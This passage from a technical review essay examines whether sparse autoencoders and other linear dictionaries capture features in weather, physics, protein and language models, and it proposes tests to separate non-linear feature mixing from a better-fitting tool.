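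This experiment is the best illustration of the case against requiring non-linear dictionaries. Scaling a latent's coefficient moves each activation along one fixed vector, yet the forecast changed in a way that was consistent with a quadratic relation between wind and pressure. The later layers can supply the non-linearity. As MacMillan and Ouellette note, those layers may also have corrected an unphysical change, so the result doesn't establish that the latent contains a complete description of a cyclone. The experiment also didn't test interactions between latents, because it changed only one. It couldn't create a cyclone in calm weather either, because multiplying a coefficient of zero leaves it at zero.

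### Which properties of a cyclone can the latents track?

Liu and colleagues, in their October 2026 study of cyclone attributes, used the same kind of SAE on GraphCast's 512-entry activations, again with 4,096 latents and 32 active. They trained five for each of the 16 layers, 80 in all, and examined 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019 at 2,115 points in time. They compared each latent with three properties of the storms. These are the median results for the latent in layer 8 that best matches cyclone position, from the first of the five SAEs:

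| Property | Measure | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | F1 for overlap between the latent's active nodes and the storm's area | 0.512 | 0.203 for the next-best latent |
| Pressure pattern | Rank correlation between coefficients and low pressure around the storm | 0.644 | No separate baseline |
| Intensity | Peak coefficient minus depth of the low, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.180 | Median error of 0.252 if the coefficient is always zero |

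The latent follows position and pressure pattern fairly well, but the intensity result is weak. Because positive and negative differences can cancel, the median size of the error must be at least 0.180, so the latent improves on a constant reading of zero by at most 29%. Zero is also an easy baseline to beat, because a constant reading of 0.252, the typical intensity, could not do worse and would probably do much better, despite containing no information about a particular storm.

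This may also explain why intensity seems to be spread so widely across the dictionary. Liu and colleagues calculated an effective number of latents for each property, which equals n if n latents match the property equally well and no others match it at all. The effective number was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for pressure pattern and 703 for intensity. A latent can count towards the 703 merely because its rescaled peak is usually closer to a typical storm's intensity than zero is.

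Position and pressure pattern share an effective number of only 4.4 latents. Low pressure is part of what a cyclone is, so the two would overlap even if GraphCast didn't bind them together. Liu and colleagues say that their analysis can't separate the physical correlation from how GraphCast encodes it or how the SAE divides it up. Of the four latents that best match position, two become more active towards the lowest pressure and two become less active. An SAE could produce this division by covering one multi-dimensional storm feature with several latents or by finding several one-dimensional features.

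The comparison across layers is more informative. Up to layer 7, the leading latent matches the cyclone's current position at least as well as its position six hours later. From layer 8 on, it matches the later position better, and the pressure pattern shows the same shift at layer 9. A storm's future position depends non-linearly on the current weather, so we would expect this shift if GraphCast computed that position and then represented it in a form that an additive dictionary can recover. The evidence is only suggestive, since a cyclone doesn't move far in six hours and the researchers made no interventions.

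### Steering a fluid simulator

In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) looked for directions without an SAE. They studied Walrus, a transformer trained to continue simulations of many physical systems, from fluids to exploding stars. They ran it on flows with vortices and on smooth flows, averaged each group's activations in the last block before the output, and took the difference between the two averages. During a new simulation, they added a multiple of this difference to the activations and rescaled the result to the activations' original length.

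Adding the difference produced vortices in a smooth flow, and subtracting it removed existing ones. The same method gave directions that changed how much a fluid mixed and how fast a simulation ran. The vortex direction also had an effect outside fluid dynamics, turning moving spots into spirals in a simulated chemical reaction. Fear and colleagues interpret these results as support for the linear representation hypothesis, though they judged the effects mainly from images of the simulations.

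The strongest pictures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the difference added in the main experiments contained a separate vector for each position on the grid. Adding it was a little like adding a picture of a vortex. Only the version that averages these vectors into one and adds that everywhere tests whether rotation has a single direction. This version gave a smaller and less well-formed vortex, even at a strength of 0.7 compared with 0.2 for the full pattern. But subtracting the averaged vector gave a natural-looking smooth flow, while subtracting the full pattern inverted the pressure field. Fear and colleagues accept that this inversion doesn't fit a linear steering response.

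They also found what looks like a threshold. A flow already close to forming a vortex needed only a small push, while one far from it needed a push so large that the pressure and velocity became unphysical, and sometimes no vortex formed at all. This threshold could arise without a curved response in the activations, because Walrus feeds each prediction back in as the next input, so a small disturbance can grow or die away over many steps, as it can in a real fluid.

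Shi and colleagues report that Rosenfeld and Sonnewald trained an SAE with over 20,000 latents on one layer of the same model, Walrus, and got less tidy results. Across different setups of the same type of flow, similar latents recurred only intermittently and in parts, and they did not match the standard ways physicists decompose a flow. Steering and SAEs both assume additive mixing, so the difference in results may come from how the SAE's latents are selected. Fear and colleagues decided in advance to look for vortices, whereas SAE training finds latents that lower a loss, and that loss does not measure whether they match physicists' decompositions.

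### Proteins and cells

Couplings are also common in biology. For example, two mutations in a protein can together do more or less damage than the sum of their separate effects. Researchers who study protein models have still mostly used linear dictionaries, and *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* presents the linear representations of SAEs as a way around the models' non-linearity. Cheon draws the opposite conclusion for weather, that non-linearity calls for a non-linear dictionary.

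In the best-known example, *InterPLM* (2024), Simon and Zou trained SAEs on ESM-2, a model that treats a protein's chain of amino acids like text. They found up to 2,548 interpretable latents per layer, which correlated with up to 143 known biological concepts, such as the sites where a protein binds other molecules. Other latents seemed coherent but matched no existing annotation. The method also scales to a protein model with 6 billion parameters, for which *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes an SAE with 16,384 latents.

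Agreement with a database shows that a latent is recognisable, but two other results relate latents to laboratory measurements. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares mutated proteins with their normal versions. The more positions at which a mutation lowered a concept latent, the more function the protein had lost in experiments, although the method used no experimental results. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* studies a model that predicts how much heat small antibodies can withstand. Replacing the model's activations with an SAE's latents did not reduce the accuracy of the predictions, so the sparse description lost nothing important for that task.

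Results from models of single cells are less encouraging. Shi and colleagues summarise work by Kendiukhov, who studied two such models and found that 29% to 59% of their latents matched entries in biological databases. Kendiukhov then compared the latents with experiments that suppress transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off. Only 3 of 48 factors produced a response in the latents that was specific to the genes they control. The models may have learned which genes tend to be active together without learning which genes control which. If so, the activations don't contain information about control, and changing the dictionary could not recover it.

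### Which failures would favour which dictionary?

All these successes used either a linear decoder or a single added direction. They show that additive tools can recover some physical features, but not that they recover all of them, because researchers mostly checked for phenomena that already had names. A cyclone latent may also represent a compound of rotation, low pressure and moisture that the SAE had to learn as a separate item. The failures are also inconclusive. An F1 of 0.1 for blocking means that no single latent matches the labels well, which could happen for many reasons, and it would take more specific kinds of failure to distinguish between them.

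A spline gate would be useful if an ordinary SAE repeatedly used several latents to represent one bent response, like the ReLU pairs described earlier. For blocking, a researcher could look for a weighted sum of the activation's entries that orders the nodes from no blocking to fully developed blocking. If one exists and a ReLU or TopK latent still can't reproduce the matching contribution to the activation, the gate may be the problem. If none exists, a spline won't help, because a KAN-SAE latent also begins with a single weighted sum.

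Latents that are active one after another along a physical scale would suggest a multi-dimensional feature. The daily cycle in GraphCast is a good candidate, because time of day is circular and separate latents are active at different hours. Their dictionary vectors might lie close to a plane, ordered by the local time at which each latent is most active. If so, a single circle would describe them more simply than a list of latents. Hours have intermediate values, unlike weekdays, so a weather model is a good place to test whether such a circle is continuous. A spline gate would not reveal the circle, because it leaves the decoder unchanged.

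An interaction term would be the right remedy for errors that appear only when two conditions occur together. Cyclones, for example, need both a warm sea and winds that change little with height. Suppose an SAE reconstructed activations well when only one of these conditions held, but always erred in the same direction when both did. Changing how either latent responds on its own could not correct this error without worsening reconstruction when that condition occurs alone. A compound latent, which represents both conditions together, could correct it, but only for combinations in the SAE's training data. Failures on combinations missing from that data would therefore be the strongest evidence that an interaction term is needed. Record-breaking weather often combines familiar conditions in an unfamiliar way, but neither GraphCast study compares reconstruction errors for such cases.

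## How to tell non-linear mixing from a better-fitting tool

If a spline or polynomial dictionary reconstructs a model's activations better than an ordinary SAE with the same number of latents, that is useful, but it doesn't establish that the model mixes features non-linearly. An ordinary SAE makes errors even on activations that are exact sums of feature directions, and a more flexible dictionary can remove some of these errors. Much of the disagreement about non-linear dictionaries is therefore about whether a better score is evidence of how the network mixes features or only of how well the tool fits.

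### Errors on perfectly additive data

The earlier example with three feature directions at 120° shows how this can happen. If each feature is either present or absent, and at most two are present at a time, there are seven possible inputs. The inner product of the activation with the first feature's direction is 1 if that feature is alone and ½ if another is present too. A ReLU SAE that computes each feature's value from this inner product therefore reconstructs every pair at half its true length, even though its dictionary is exactly right.

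No choice of encoder weights lets a ReLU latent read the first feature correctly. Its weighted sum plus a constant would have to equal 1 at three activations that don't lie on a line. In a plane, that forces it to equal 1 everywhere, including where the feature is absent. JumpReLU has the same limit, because above its threshold it passes on the weighted input unchanged. A spline gate can be 0 at −1, −½ and 0, and 1 at ½ and 1, which lets each latent read its feature correctly on all seven inputs. A KAN-SAE could therefore beat a ReLU SAE here, even though the activations are plain sums.

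Sparse optimisation also finds the right coefficients in this example, because it solves for each activation separately. An SAE learns one encoder in advance and applies it to every activation, which statisticians call amortised inference. The amortisation gap is how much worse the encoder's coefficients are than the best sparse coefficients for the same activations.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a standard encoder can't always avoid this gap. Suppose there are more features than dimensions, any two features can be active together, and sparse optimisation could recover them. For simplicity, this version of the argument leaves out the constants. If only feature 1 is active, with the value 1, latent 1 must have a weighted input of 1 and every other latent an input of zero or less. If feature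 2 is also active, its input is added, but latent 1 must still get exactly 1, so feature 2 must contribute nothing to it. This holds for every pair of features, so there can be no interference. That requires at least as many dimensions as features, which contradicts the first assumption.

Like the earlier worst-case results, the theorem doesn't rule out a one-step encoder that reads most inputs correctly. O'Neill and colleagues add that multi-step methods can get closer to the best coefficients.

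They also measured the gap on synthetic activations in 8 dimensions, with three of 16 features active at a time, and scored each method by the average correlation between the true and recovered values. When they trained encoders directly on the true values, an encoder with a wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the standard one. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. When they supplied the true dictionary instead, the encoder with the hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard one, and optimising the coefficients separately for each activation worked best.

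In practice, an SAE has to learn both the dictionary and the coefficients. In that setting, the deeper encoder recovered the coefficients only slightly better than the standard one, while sparse coding, which uses optimisation throughout training, did more than 10% better. The deeper encoder and sparse coding both learned dictionaries about 10% closer to the true one than the standard encoder did. Some of sparse coding's lead may simply be because a ReLU encoder can't output negative numbers. O'Neill and colleagues drew the feature values from a normal distribution, so about half of them were negative.

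The effect also appears outside synthetic data. On GPT-2 Small, a deeper encoder with an ordinary linear decoder reduced the normalised squared error from 0.061 to 0.055, with an average of 31 active latents instead of 36. A more flexible encoder can thus lower the error by about a tenth while the reconstruction is still a sum of features.

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap disappears only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return the best sparse coefficients for every activation. A researcher can measure the gap by keeping an SAE's dictionary and replacing its encoder with sparse optimisation. Cheon's comparison lacks this baseline too.

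### Othello and the choice of features

A network can also seem non-linear because researchers describe its features in the wrong terms. The best-known example is a GPT-style model trained on games of Othello, a two-player board game with black and white discs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lists it as a reported case of a non-linear representation, but also cites a reply by Nanda and colleagues. The original researchers tried to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty, and non-linear readouts did much better than linear ones. Nanda and colleagues instead labelled the discs "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, and linear readouts then worked well.

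A little algebra shows why the description matters. Let c be 1 for a black disc, −1 for a white one and 0 for an empty square, and let t be 1 if black moves next and −1 if white does. The "mine or yours" value is then

```
m = c × t        and therefore        c = m × t
```

Suppose the network writes m along a direction w and t along another. A weighted sum can recover m, but recovering the colour c requires multiplying m by t. Because c equals m on black's turns and −m on white's turns, m doesn't help a linear readout of colour across all turns.

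The same change of description affects whether the features seem to interact. The square contributes c × t × w to the activation when described by colour and turn, which looks like an interaction. With "mine" and "yours" as the features, the same contribution is m × w, an ordinary scaled direction. The Othello experiments tested readout rather than mixing, but anyone who claims to have found an interaction has to consider whether a better list of features would remove it.

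*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports that no pretrained large language model was then known to use a non-linear representation of a variable that affects its behaviour. This is some evidence for the linear view, although most researchers had searched with linear methods.

Sometimes no amount of data can single out one description. This is a problem of identifiability, meaning whether the data determine the underlying features uniquely. If two yes-or-no features interact, the activation takes four values: 0, w₁, w₂ and w₁ + w₂ + v. Three descriptions fit these values perfectly:

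- two features that interact
- three features that add, the third being "both present", with the direction v
- three features that exclude each other ("only the first", "only the second" and "both"), with the directions w₁, w₂ and w₁ + w₂ + v

The sparsity penalty favours the last description for common combinations, but the network may compute its activations differently. To choose between the descriptions, a researcher has to test which one correctly predicts new combinations or the effects of interventions.

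SAEs can also miss the correct features when the data are additive by construction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made synthetic activations by adding up random directions, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and 20 active on average. They gave each SAE the correct number of total and active latents. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE found 99.9% of the directions. Three other types explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. One of them, BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents rather than the number for each input, found 3 of the 3,200.

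When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. The features in these tests were independent, unlike those in text, and 20 active features are a lot for 100 dimensions. Still, the SAEs left 29% of the variance unexplained in data that contained only sums. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues left up to 35% unexplained, which could therefore happen without interactions.

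### The variance that SAEs leave unexplained

Some researchers call the variance that SAEs fail to reproduce "dark matter". In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied it in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE, they computed the error (the activation minus its reconstruction) and fitted a linear map to predict the error from the activation. They call the part the map predicts "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error".

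The linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, wider SAEs with the same number of active latents had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error. If this continues, making SAEs wider won't remove the nonlinear error.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark suggest that much of the linear error consists of features the SAE has not learned. If an SAE lacks a feature whose direction is nearly at right angles to the others, the SAE's error is that feature's contribution, which a linear map can extract from the activation. The nonlinear error seems to contain fewer of these unlearned features. When they trained a new SAE on each type of error, the one for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable.

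The name "nonlinear error" is misleading in a debate about mixing. It means only that the error isn't a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Suppose the activation is tw, a single feature with the value t ≥ 0, and the SAE reads it with a threshold of 0.75. The error is then

```
tw − ReLU(t − 0.75)w = min(t, 0.75)w
```

The SAE's error rises with t up to 0.75 and then stays constant, so a linear map can't predict all of it, even though the activation is perfectly additive.

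A true interaction can also count as linear error. If the network writes f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₁f₂v and the SAE has learned only the first two directions, its error is f₁f₂v. A linear map can predict this error exactly if v is at right angles to w₁ and w₂. The split between linear and non-linear error therefore doesn't separate additive from non-additive mixing.

The researchers' simulations suggest that the nonlinear error comes mostly from the SAE. They took an SAE's reconstructions, which are sums by construction, and passed them through the SAE again as artificial activations. Adding noise to the SAE's output raised the estimated nonlinear error, with a correlation of 0.90, compared with only 0.14 for noise added to the activations. However, the simulation did not include interactions, and a similar one with random directions did not work as expected.

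A better encoder helped less than the amortisation gap might suggest. Engels, Smith and Tegmark kept the dictionaries but used a greedy optimisation to choose the coefficients. The unexplained variance fell by only 3–5%, and the nonlinear error hardly changed, so the encoder alone seems to account for little of the error in these SAEs. The dictionaries could still be wrong, partly because they were trained with the weaker encoder.

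Engels, Smith and Tegmark also report that a weighted sum of an activation's entries predicts its squared length almost perfectly, which they find reassuring for the linear representation hypothesis. We would expect this if features were yes-or-no and at right angles to each other, because each feature that is present would add a fixed amount to the squared length. But just as a large residual can't prove that features interact, this test can't rule it out, because an interaction vector v at right angles to the rest would also add a fixed amount whenever it appeared.

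### Scores that random directions can match

Evaluations other than reconstruction have a similar weakness. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, then trained them again with some parts held at or near random values. In the mildest version, each dictionary vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 (1 means the same direction) with its random starting point.

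These restricted SAEs did almost as well as the fully trained ones. With a JumpReLU gate, they explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained SAEs. With BatchTopK, a language model given a short description of a latent could predict when it would be active with an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90. The restricted SAEs were also about as good for editing facts in a model, such as making it place Paris in Japan without changing the language it associates with the city.

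This restriction leaves more room for learning than it seems to. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that point, whereas two random vectors in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the dictionary completely, the explained variance fell to 58% and the editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62, so training the directions does matter for these two measures.

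In classification with a single latent, an SAE with a completely random dictionary reached the same accuracy as the fully trained one, 0.70, at one level of sparsity. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. PolySAE's clearest improvement over standard SAEs was on this kind of task. The improvement may be real, but it is weak evidence about how the network combines features. Shi and colleagues make a similar distinction by grading claims about features on a scale, from being present in an activation to explaining the network's computation. Claims near the top require an intervention.

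Interventions also need controls if the tool is flexible enough. Researchers often test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm by looking for a reversible map from its activations to the algorithm's variables. They set one variable to the value it has for a different input, map the result back into an activation and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would. The map is usually a rotation, so they assume that the network represents the variables linearly.

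Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test is uninformative without such a restriction. If the map can be any reversible function, it can align any network with any algorithm for the same task, under fairly mild assumptions. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for every possible output, each layer has some activation that leads to it. Roughly, the map can then work like a lookup table that identifies the input and moves the activation to a point that gives the required output.

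Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned. In one task, a model had to complete a sentence such as "Kristi gave it to" after text that mentions Juana and Kristi. With a flexible map, the test gave a perfect score even for Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only for a fully trained model. Flexible maps don't always succeed in practice. For one algorithm in a simpler task, the score stayed near 50% with every kind of map.

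KAN-SAE and PolySAE are far less flexible than these maps, so their results can still be meaningful despite the theorem. But the theorem shows why a good fit is weaker evidence when the tool is more flexible. A simple control is to apply the same tool to a copy of the network with random weights, as MacMillan and Ouellette did for GraphCast.

### A more decisive test

The test should begin with synthetic activations, so that the researchers know whether the features mix linearly. One dataset would contain only sums of feature directions. Another would use the same features but add an extra vector, at several strengths, when certain pairs occur together. The directions should resemble those of a trained SAE, since random directions behaved differently in the simulations by Engels, Smith and Tegmark. Some pairs of features should never occur together in the training data.

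The researchers would then train ReLU, TopK, spline and polynomial models on both datasets and on activations from a real network. They would give the ReLU and TopK SAEs a few more latents to match the parameters that the other models use for control points or product terms. The spline model's gate rarely outputs an exact zero, so the researchers could keep only its k largest coefficients to match the number of active latents.

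Fixing a polynomial model's product terms at zero would show how much those terms contribute to any improvement. Sparse optimisation over each linear dictionary would also show how much of the error comes from the encoder. If the spline model beats the ReLU SAE by as much on the additive dataset as on the real activations, its lead on the real ones isn't evidence of non-linear mixing.

The pairs left out of training are the most informative, because an SAE can't have learned a compound latent for them. If features add, an additive model that has learned both features should handle such a pair as well as any other. If the network adds a vector v for the pair, a polynomial model can predict v only if it follows a pattern shared by other pairs. If every pair has its own arbitrary v, both models fail.

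For a real network, researchers can look for v without any dictionary by making four versions of an input, with neither property, only the first, only the second, and both:

```
x(both) − x(first) − x(second) + x(neither)
```

If the properties contribute separately, everything cancels, including the contribution of the rest of the input. If the network also adds v for the combination, v is left over. For example, if the four activations are (1, 1, 0.5), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), the remainder is (0, 0, 0.5). Gupta and colleagues used the same idea when they made seven versions of each excerpt, one for each weekday.

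If the remainder lies along the first feature's direction, the network may simply have computed a different value for that feature because the second was present. If it lies in a new direction, it could be a separate feature for the compound. The case for an interaction is strong only if the remainders for many pairs follow a rule that correctly predicts the remainders for new pairs.

Steering two features together seems like an obvious test, but later layers can distort the result. Suppose that a layer adds its features perfectly and that a later neuron computes

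```
ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1.5)
```

If both features start at 0, raising either one to 1 has no effect on this neuron, but raising both gives 0.5. The joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects, even though the features don't interact in the layer that the researcher steered. The opposite problem can arise near the end of a network. If little non-linear computation remains, the effects of two vectors will add almost linearly, however the network normally combines the two features. In both cases the researcher added the vectors by hand, so the response doesn't show what the network itself would have written.

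To avoid this problem, the researchers would compare the model's output for a natural activation with its output for the activation that additive mixing predicts. They would run the model on the input with both properties, then run it again with the activation replaced by x(first) + x(second) − x(neither). The later layers are the same in both runs, so any change in the output must come from the difference between the two activations. The researchers could then add a v estimated from other inputs to the predicted activation. If this restores the original output and adding a random vector of the same length doesn't, the model contains the interaction and uses it.

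All of this would need several layers and several random seeds, since the seed alone made a large difference to how well GraphCast latents matched cyclones. The table gives an outcome that would count against each position:

| Position | Outcome that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Features are single directions that add | Remainders are much larger than in the additive synthetic data, and a polynomial model predicts them for new pairs |
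| Some features need several dimensions | Separate on–off latents reconstruct and steer as well with no more parameters, and points between their directions have no distinct effect |
| Features interact when they combine | Product terms don't improve predictions for new pairs, and the additive replacement leaves the output unchanged |
| Each latent needs its own curve | A TopK SAE, or sparse optimisation over a ReLU SAE's dictionary, does as well with the same number of active latents |

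The result against interactions counts as evidence only if the same polynomial model recovered interactions of similar strength from the synthetic data. Otherwise, training may have failed to recover an interaction that exists, as PolySAE's reconstruction errors suggest can happen.
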